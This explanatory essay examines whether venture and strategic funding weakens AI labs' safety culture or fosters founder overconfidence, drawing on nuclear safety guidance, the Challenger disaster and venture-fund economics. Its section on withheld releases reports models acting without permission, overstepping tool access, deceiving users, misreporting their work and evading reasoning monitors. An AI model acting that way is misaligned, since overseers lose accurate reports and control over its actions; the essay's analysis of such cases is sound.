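# Whether venture-capital funding shapes AI labs' safety culture and overconfidence in their own judgement

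## The claim, and how AI labs are funded

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some began as start-ups, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Others, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, are part of large technology firms. Training and running these models takes so many specialised chips that the start-ups have had to raise more money than almost any young company before them. Critics claim that this dependence on investors does harm because investors who hope for very large returns press the labs to move faster and check less. They also say these investors prefer founders with great faith in their own judgement, who then make risky decisions that few people can overrule.

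The claim concerns safety culture and overconfidence, which are separate. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine what an organisation does when safety conflicts with speed, cost or revenue. Overconfidence is more trust in one's own ability, rank or accuracy than the evidence supports. A lab could have a poor safety culture without being overconfident, or the reverse, and its funding could cause one problem but not the other.

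### Some terms from finance

A company can raise money without borrowing by selling equity, meaning shares in its ownership. Private companies do this in periodic funding rounds, in which they agree a price with a group of investors and issue new shares to them. Venture capital is money that professional funds invest in young private companies this way, expecting most of the companies to fail and a few to return enough to cover the losses.

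A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The investors therefore valued the company at $900 billion before their investment and got a little under 7 per cent of it. Any such valuation rests largely on forecasts. OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024 was about 13 times the revenue it projected for the following year, Fortune (2024) calculated.

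In a tender offer, investors buy shares at a set price from people who already own them, often employees. This lets employees turn their shares into cash but raises no money for the company. Anthropic's employees sold shares this way at a valuation of $350 billion. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, they sold less than the $6 billion of stock that investors wanted because many preferred to wait for the public offering.

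An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion before expenses, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. It was the largest stock-market debut on record, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). That article gives a lower total because it was published before some extra shares were sold.

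Reported valuations of a company can differ even when its share price is public. News reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The price rose to $97 by the end of the first day, yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a lower figure. The two valuations are probably based on different numbers of shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees with stock options.

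Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists its shares, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors would pay less for the stock because of these duties.

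### Who pays for which lab

The sums are large mainly because computing power is expensive and labs have to reserve it years ahead. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

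The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the accounts as showing that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion of it, so it was not relying on each new funding round to keep operating. But that cash and the proceeds of the listing together come to less than a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. The rest has to come from fast-growing revenue or more investors.

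OpenAI's largest funding round closed in March 2026, with $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. The largest commitments came from technology companies: $50 billion from Amazon, and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon's commitment included $35 billion that depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, which invest to win business or technology as well as for financial return. OpenAI (2026) also listed venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Sequoia, state-owned investors including Singapore's Temasek, and asset managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity, which invest other people's savings.

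In the autumn OpenAI was in talks to raise up to $30 billion more from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue, as a bridge to a public offering, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to a CNBC report relayed in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

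Anthropic has a similar mixture of backers. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, listed venture firms including Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and the technology companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of the money goes back to the investors. Amazon put about $8 billion into Anthropic from 2023 onwards and has since added more, while Anthropic has committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic projected in its pre-listing filing that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent after the offering, in shares that generally carry no votes. In the same filing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft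 as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, raised its early money from venture firms, sovereign funds and chip companies. It now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which held its own public offering in June 2026. Outside investors can therefore no longer buy a share of the lab without also buying a share of the rockets and satellites.

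Two younger labs are much more like typical venture-backed start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Each raised about $2 billion during 2025, before it had a product on sale. The venture firm Greenoaks led Safe Superintelligence's round, and Andreessen Horowitz led the round for Thinking Machines.

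Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group get their money from their parent companies, mostly from advertising and, in Google's case, cloud revenue, rather than raising their own. The distinction between them and investor-funded labs became less clear in mid-2026, when Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios noted. But Google's investors are buying into a profitable company with many other businesses, and DeepMind does not depend on a venture fund to pay for its next model.

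| Lab | Main sources of money | Recent fundraising | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture firms, strategic investors, sovereign funds, asset managers; public shareholders since November 2026 | About $141 billion before listing; about $118 billion more at listing, including a private sale to technology companies | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, fully diluted |
| OpenAI | Strategic investors, venture firms, sovereign funds, asset managers | $122 billion committed (March 2026); $15 billion (November 2026) | $1.25 trillion |
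| xAI | SpaceX | $75 billion in SpaceX's public offering (June 2026) | No separate figure |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture firms, some strategic investors | About $2 billion (2025) | $32 billion (2025) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Venture firms, some strategic investors | About $2 billion (2025) | $12 billion (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's corporate revenue | None of its own | No separate figure |
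| Meta | Corporate revenue | None for the lab alone | No separate figure |

### How much of this is venture capital

Little of the recent money is venture capital in the strict sense. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, or 90 per cent, and more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks. The remaining sum, less than $9 billion or around 7 per cent, came from venture firms, Microsoft, hedge funds, asset managers and state-owned investors. Counting SoftBank as a venture investor would raise the venture share to up to about a third. OpenAI calls SoftBank a strategic partner, but it also runs some of the world's largest technology investment funds.

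Venture firms were more prominent in Anthropic's May round. Sequoia and Greenoaks were two of the four lead investors, and cloud companies accounted for $15 billion of the $65 billion raised. Six months later, Anthropic raised nearly twice as much at its listing, from the public and from seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic is now worth over a trillion dollars and anyone can buy its shares, so it is no longer a venture investment in the usual sense.

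There are some decent reasons why people still frame the question in terms of venture capital. Venture firms backed several of these labs early, when the labs were settling who would own and control them. The labs also kept the form of venture deals long after they had outgrown the usual size. Fortune (2026) observed that venture investors call a private company worth $1 billion a "unicorn" but have no word for one worth $1 trillion, and that few start-ups ever reach a Series H (the letters count the rounds), the name Anthropic gave its May round. Most importantly, critics object to a way of investing in which investors fund losses and fast growth now in the hope of an enormous return. Amazon or a sovereign fund can invest this way too, but it takes evidence to show whether they do, because a cloud company that earns money from a lab's computing bills has different incentives from a fund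 that only wants the shares to rise.

### The claim as two arguments

The first argument runs from money to safety.

1. Investors in AI labs gain from risk. They share in the profits if a gamble succeeds, they can lose no more than they put in, and most of the external harm, the damage to people outside the company, costs them nothing.
2. Investors can influence what a lab does, either through control rights (votes, board seats and vetoes) or through informal control, the influence that comes from supplying money, chips or customers that the lab needs.
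3. That influence weakens the lab's decisions when safety conflicts with speed, cost or revenue.

If all three hold, labs that depend on such investors take less care over safety than they would with other funding. Evidence that a lab has been careless does not establish this unless there is also reason to think the same lab would have been more careful with different funding.

The premises can fail separately. Investors may want risk but have no way to get it. Or they may have plenty of influence and use it to encourage caution, if they think safety sells. This is a real possibility, since Nolan attributed part of Anthropic's popularity with business customers to its focus on safety. An investor who believed that would have a financial reason to protect the safety work, or at least the part customers notice. That reason is weaker when harm to the public never affects customers, so the argument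 is most plausible there.

The second argument runs from money to judgement.

1. Investors favour founders who show great confidence in themselves and in their plans.
2. Success and founder control, an arrangement that gives founders decisive votes whatever share of the company they own, then leave those founders without effective checks.
3. Their overconfidence leads them to make risky choices, for instance to trust their own view that a model is safe when the tests are inconclusive.

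There is a gap between the first premise and the third, because a founder who is confident of success may be right rather than overconfident. The argument works only if investors reward more confidence than the evidence supports, or if success inflates confidence that was reasonable at the start. The second is easy to imagine at an AI lab. Anthropic's valuation rose roughly sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. That is strong evidence that its leaders understood their market, but much weaker evidence that they can judge the dangers of a new model. Someone who has just been so right about the market may treat that success as evidence of both.

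The two arguments are also in tension, because the first assumes that investors can influence the lab and the second assumes that nobody can overrule its founders. At Anthropic the founders' joint company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which supports the second argument and means the first has to rely on informal control. Both could still be true at different labs or at different times, or because investors influence how fast a lab must grow but not whether a particular model is ready. But a critic cannot use the same fact, such as a founder's majority of votes, as proof of both.

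Each argument has a main rival explanation, which attributes much of what the critics observe to a different cause. For weak safety decisions, the rival explanation is competition. A lab that expects another lab to release a similar model next month has a reason to hurry no matter who funds it, so on this view Google DeepMind and Meta should feel much the same pressure as OpenAI. For overconfidence, the rival explanation is that people who start an AI lab tend to believe, before investors fund them, that very powerful AI is coming and that they should be among those who build it.

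## What safety culture is, and what can be seen of it inside AI labs

To find out whether investors weaken a lab's safety culture, we need a way to tell a strong culture from a weak one. The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1980s. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test for which its operators had switched off several safety systems. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year. Others in the industry adopted the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it and set out some ways to check for it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

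By their definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Somebody therefore has to find out how large each danger is, so that the organisation can respond in proportion rather than treat every worry as an emergency. Managers are responsible for the framework, such as clear duties, enough staff and regular reviews, while staff are responsible for asking questions, working carefully and telling others what they find.

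A written policy is not the same thing as a safety culture. The nuclear experts warned that good procedures are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and they expected every organisation to insist "this is what we do already". According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein advised looking for conflicts between what an organisation does and what its leaders say it values, then asking what drives the behaviour. At an AI lab, the obvious place to look is the safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. Outsiders can read what the lab has promised in the framework, but they learn about its culture only when the lab has to give something up to keep its promises.

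Safety research is also different from safety culture. A lab can employ excellent researchers who study how models deceive people and still release a model before testing is finished.

A good accident record over only a few years is also weak evidence. A careless lab with a one in ten chance of causing a serious accident each year would still have a slightly better than even chance of getting through six years without one. Nuclear plants run for decades and log many minor faults, so their records are stronger evidence than those of the leading AI start-ups, which are young and change their product every few months.

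### How standards slip

An organisation can lose a careful culture without anyone deciding to give it up. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at the US space agency NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Vaughan concluded from the records that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed. She had begun with the usual explanation, that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

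It changed in small steps. The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the seals. Gas damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The engineers calculated that the seal had enough margin and that a second seal would back it up, and they approved more flights. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to prove them right. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. They had little data on how the seals performed in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

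Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People gradually accept as normal what their earlier standard would have ruled out, and they have a plausible reason at every step.

NASA had promised frequent flights on a tight budget, and in her account its engineers came to see schedule and cost as an ordinary part of doing the job well. If AI labs work the same way, investors could change a lab's decisions without ever asking it to release a model, because staff would already know how much growth investors expected when they last put money in. Critics can therefore make their case without finding an order from an investor, but they still need some evidence that the pressure came from investors.

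### Signs that outsiders can look for

Attitudes are hard to observe, so the nuclear experts looked for practices that follow from them. Several of these have equivalents at AI labs.

One visible sign of safety culture is who can stop a release. Large nuclear organisations are supposed to have an independent internal safety unit that reports to senior managers. In late September 2026 OpenAI proposed similar rules for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Senior managers would have a veto, and serious alarms would pause training automatically, according to a news item carried with DoNews' *OpenAI 在 Codex 上线 GPT-6.1 Sol 模型*. We would know that such a veto works in practice only after someone had used it against a popular project and kept their job.

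Another visible sign is how much time labs allow for safety testing. The nuclear guidance calls for enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had about three days to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to MindStudio, a software company. That is very little time for outsiders to study a new model. OpenAI also ran its own tests, which seem to have led to changes. MindStudio reports that in simulated hacking exercises, an earlier version took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 for a later version.

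Safety culture also depends on whether staff can report problems without suffering for it. The nuclear experts wanted managers to discipline gross negligence without teaching people to hide mistakes. At an AI lab, the concern extends to former staff, because they may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

Outsiders can also compare the resources a lab promised for safety with what it delivered. This is one of the better signs because a promise of a specific amount of staff or computing power is harder to reinterpret than a promise to "take safety seriously".

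The guidance on pay is the most relevant to venture funding. It says that incentives at a plant should reward safety as well as output. Start-ups give staff much of their pay in shares, so almost everyone, including the people who test models, gets richer if the company's value rises. A disaster would lower the value of those shares, which gives staff some reason for caution, but a weak one when the harm is unlikely, distant or hard to trace to one lab.

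### A late test result

Labs with the same evidence can behave differently. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester finds that the model hid a mistake from the user in 6 of 200 trial tasks, compared with 1 of 200 for the model already on sale. The difference could be chance, since two models that hid mistakes equally often would show a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Running a thousand trials of each model would probably show whether the difference is real, but it would take a week.

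In a strong safety culture, the head of safety postpones the launch while the trials run, and colleagues read the six transcripts to see what the model did. If the trials show that nothing was wrong, the lab has lost a week of sales, but nobody blames the tester.

In a culture that relies on procedure, managers look up the safety framework, which covers biological weapons and hacking but sets no limit on hiding mistakes. They launch on Thursday and publish the figure in the model's documentation. They have kept all their promises without anyone asking how serious the problem is.

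In a weak culture, managers reply that the old model hid mistakes too and no harm came of it. They ask the tester to prove that the new model is worse, which the tester can't do by Thursday, and they go ahead with the launch. They then judge the next model against the six-in-200 rate. The tester learns to hold back awkward results until after a launch.

Safety culture depends heavily on who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, much as a tester at an AI lab may have to prove that a model is. Funding matters here because a lab that is raising money on a forecast of rapid growth has more to lose from a delay than one with a patient owner, and its managers have more reason to hope that a worrying test result was chance.

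### What insiders have said

The best-known complaint about safety culture at an AI lab came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team. The team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

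*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an autumn 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, blames the broken promise on growing investment and competition. It argues that labs would need something like $100 billion to build their next models, and could get it only by looking normal to traditional investors or by joining a company that already had the money. On this view, they would have to give up the unusual habits that came from their worries about AI. This is a direct argument that funding changes safety culture, but Leike's complaint doesn't show that investors were the cause. ChatGPT's customers were also using OpenAI's chips, and a lab inside a large company would face the same choice between its customers and its researchers.

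In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. Until the previous month, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The link to funding is clearer here, because shares that might be worth a fortune gave the company a way to discourage criticism, although Altman said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

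Two years later Anthropic, which had a reputation for being more careful, faced similar criticism. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

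Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse them of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. His main explanation is therefore competition between labs, and investors are relevant only to the extent that they make that competition worse.

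Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

This reply can support opposite conclusions about Anthropic's culture. A senior researcher felt able to publish an alarming statement under his own name about ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public, which suggests that staff can report bad news. But under the nuclear definition, a danger must also get the attention it warrants, and no regulator would let a reactor run if its own safety chief put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten. Those who stay at Anthropic can answer that switching off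 a reactor removes its danger, whereas if one lab stops, others will build the same technology with less care. How far this excuses them depends on whether other labs would in fact do so.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives a less dramatic account. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic started in 2021 with seven people who had left OpenAI, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Its early staff came mostly from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 employees. A company that hires thousands of people in a few years will probably take on many who care less about its original purpose, and Anthropic could not have hired that many without its funding.

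Nolan also quoted Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for the industry. Adler said that many researchers he knew believed "Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful, and remained true to its vision. Adler has not worked at Anthropic, and the belief he described could be about Anthropic's technical lead as much as how carefully it works. If only the most advanced lab can build a model dangerous enough to kill everyone, that lab may be the most likely to do so even if it is more careful than the others.

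All this testimony is selective, which can make the labs look either more or less reckless than they are. Unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to resign and speak, and journalists have more reason to quote them. Many of those who speak also joined the labs because they already thought AI was very dangerous, so they may see recklessness in a decision that others would find reasonable. But employees who own valuable shares or have signed agreements have reasons to say nothing. What a person does next can also affect how much weight to give their account. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, while Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

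Insiders are most useful when they report something others can check, such as how much computing power a team received. They are less useful for explaining why a decision was made. A researcher can see that a manager chose the earlier release date but usually can't tell whether the manager was thinking of an investor, a competitor or a customer.

### Releases that labs held back or restricted

Decisions that cost a lab money are better evidence of its safety culture than its statements are. A careless lab can praise safety as easily as a careful one, but it is less likely to give up revenue for it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the lab gave up and whether it also had a business reason for the decision.

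In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. Instead it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A June 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gave some support to the worry. It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

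Anthropic's restriction on its best model delayed general sales by about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave Anthropic time to build protections and others time to repair their software. A careful company would do roughly the same, but the delay could also have helped the business, since a company that sells to banks and governments would suffer badly if criminals used its model against them.

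OpenAI made a different kind of decision in the autumn, when it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. OpenAI still released that model on 3 September, with stronger protections. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

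Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal two reasons for delaying GPT-6.1, quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about some of the things it had or hadn't done. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its instructions can also become lazy and give up on difficult tasks.

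OpenAI cancelled the release of one Astra model but kept selling GPT-6 Astra and releasing other models. The day after the cancellation, it launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's abilities at a fifth of the cost (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). It added a still cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The next Astra, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November with a safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled one would have been released.

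The cancellation still had a real downside. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI's customers had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model carries out alone. Reece thought the news would disappoint people who had been tempted away by Anthropic's latest models. The decision is evidence that somebody at OpenAI could stop a major release a few weeks before its launch.

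The later release makes it less clear how strict the standard was. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, and argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, since the tests become less reliable as models improve. His objection resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings. Comparing each model with the previous one will reveal a sudden decline, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it won't show whether the previous one was already too risky.

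OpenAI also had business reasons for caution. Its AI agents had recently broken into outside websites, and another incident would have been embarrassing. The company was also raising money. Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* that Altman was presenting the delay of OpenAI's public offering as a response to model safety concerns, not a sign of trouble in the business. Cancelling a model made that explanation more believable. There is no evidence that OpenAI cancelled it for this reason, but investors might have found the decision reassuring, in which case their influence and safety concerns both favoured cancelling the model.

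Customers would also have noticed the fault. A model that lies about its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it cared only about sales. Mythos is a somewhat better test, because the victims of a hacking tool are mostly not the people who pay for it. But OpenAI and Google now also offer their most capable hacking models only to approved users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Google pays for its lab out of its own revenue, so how a lab raises its money can't explain the practice.

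## Why venture investors favour risk

Critics who say that funding makes AI labs less safe start with what investors stand to gain. Venture investors can profit from gambles that would look foolish to someone who owned a single company, because of how their funds make money.

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions, and usually has about ten years to invest the money and return it with a profit. The firm buys shares in perhaps twenty or thirty young companies. The most the fund can lose on any company is what it paid for the shares, but the best investments can return many times their cost.

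A few investments produce most of a venture fund's profit. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data from a large investor in venture funds, in which about 6 per cent of the investments produced about 60 per cent of the returns. The most successful funds also had more failures than the others. Scott Kupor of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, has said that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund." If a fund puts equal sums into twenty companies, and nineteen fail while one returns sixty times its cost, the fund triples its money. It would only double its money if all twenty companies doubled in value.

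The managers' pay also encourages risk. They typically take 2 per cent of the fund each year and 20 per cent of any profit, but they don't share the losses. They also have to sell the shares before the fund closes at its ten-year limit, so a danger that appears in year fifteen costs them nothing unless the buyers foresee it and pay less.

### What investors offer founders

Founders have much more to fear from failure than their investors do, because most of a founder's wealth is in one company. About three quarters of venture-backed founders get nothing when the company is sold or closes. Many would therefore settle for a smaller and safer business.

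Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors want more risk than founders do. This reverses the view most scholars held for decades, that investors restrained founders by sitting on boards, releasing money in stages and replacing bad managers. In their account, founders pursue very fast growth as part of an unwritten bargain. In return, investors let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs when the company struggles, and help them find a respectable way out if it fails, such as a job at a larger company.

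The type of share that investors buy also pushes founders towards risk. It usually carries a liquidation preference, which is a right to recover the investment from a sale before founders and employees get anything. Broughman and Wansley illustrate the effect with an imaginary start-up that needs $20 million. A careful strategy would make it worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, all equally likely, for an average of $33 million. A risky strategy would give it a 50% chance of being worth nothing, a 25% chance of being worth $50 million and a 25% chance of being worth $150 million, for an average of $50 million.

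In this example, four times as much money is worth only twice as much to the founder. If everyone held ordinary shares, the founder would choose the careful strategy, because it always pays something. With a liquidation preference, the first $20 million goes to the investors, so the founder gets nothing from a sale at $12 million or $20 million. The careful strategy then pays the founder nothing in half of the cases, which makes the risky one more attractive.

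Heavy spending can have a similar effect. A company that has lost a lot of money can repay its investors only by becoming extremely profitable, so modest success stops being an attractive goal for the founders as well. AI labs are an extreme case, because a steady medium-sized business could never pay for the computing power that Anthropic has promised to buy.

Broughman and Wansley also give examples of investors asking for speed. The chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance start-up, told a director from Andreessen Horowitz that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The director told him to hire five times as many. Zenefits later got into trouble for letting people sell insurance without a licence. Reid Hoffman, an investor who co-founded LinkedIn, advises fast-growing start-ups to "let fires burn", by which he means leaving problems alone until they threaten the company's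 survival. But he accepts that companies working in synthetic biology, where a mistake can hurt people outside the company, need tighter controls.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how often investors push for risk. Broughman and Wansley can't observe what investors say in private, so they rely on public statements and on well-known failures such as WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Investors who quietly encourage caution rarely make the news. Broughman and Wansley also partly accept another explanation for lax oversight, which is that venture firms were competing for popular founders and offered them easier terms. Investors who merely tolerate risk to win a deal would have no reason to push a careful lab to hurry.

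### A worked example

Suppose a venture fund pays $1 billion for nearly all the shares in an AI lab. If the lab is careful, the stake will be worth $3 billion. If the lab rushes, the stake has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $50 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Rushing also brings a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in harm to others.

| | Careful lab | Rushed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the fund's stake | $3 billion | $5 billion |
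| Chance that the fund loses its $1 billion | None | 90 per cent |
| Expected external harm | None | $10 billion |
| Average value of the stake minus expected harm | $3 billion | −$5 billion |

The fund prefers to rush because a rushed lab returns $5 billion on average and a careful one returns $3 billion. A 90 per cent chance of losing everything would worry an investor with only one stake, but a fund with twenty such stakes, in labs that succeed or fail independently, has only a 12 per cent chance of losing them all. About six times in ten, the fund ends up richer than if every lab had been careful. Rushing raises the managers' pay by an even larger proportion than it raises the fund's return. If this stake were their whole fund, their 20 per cent share of the profit would be $400 million with a careful lab and $980 million on average with a rushed one.

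A founder might choose differently. Suppose the founder owns the few remaining shares, which will be worth $30 million if the lab is careful. If it rushes, they have a 10 per cent chance of being worth $500 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. If four times as much money is worth only twice as much to the founder, the gamble is worth no more to them than a guaranteed $5 million, so they would much rather be careful.

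Now suppose an investor has let the founder sell four fifths of those shares for $24 million. Failure would cost the founder only the remaining $6 million, so by the same calculation the founder would narrowly prefer to rush. Lab employees who have sold shares in a tender offer are in a similar position. But early sales don't always encourage risk, because people who are already rich can also afford to turn down more money.

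Society loses because rushing earns the owners $2 billion on average but costs everyone else $10 billion. This result depends on the numbers. If the chance of disaster were 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the gain and the harm would balance. If the fund's stake were a tenth of the lab, the owners together would gain $20 billion by rushing, more than the expected harm. The example also leaves out what customers gain from having a better product sooner.

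Rushing is therefore bad for society on balance only if the possible harm is very large compared with the value of the lab, and the leading labs are now worth more than a trillion dollars. People who fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic or could escape human control have harms of that size in mind. Those who expect nothing worse than some costly hacking can accept everything above about venture funds and still think the labs should hurry.

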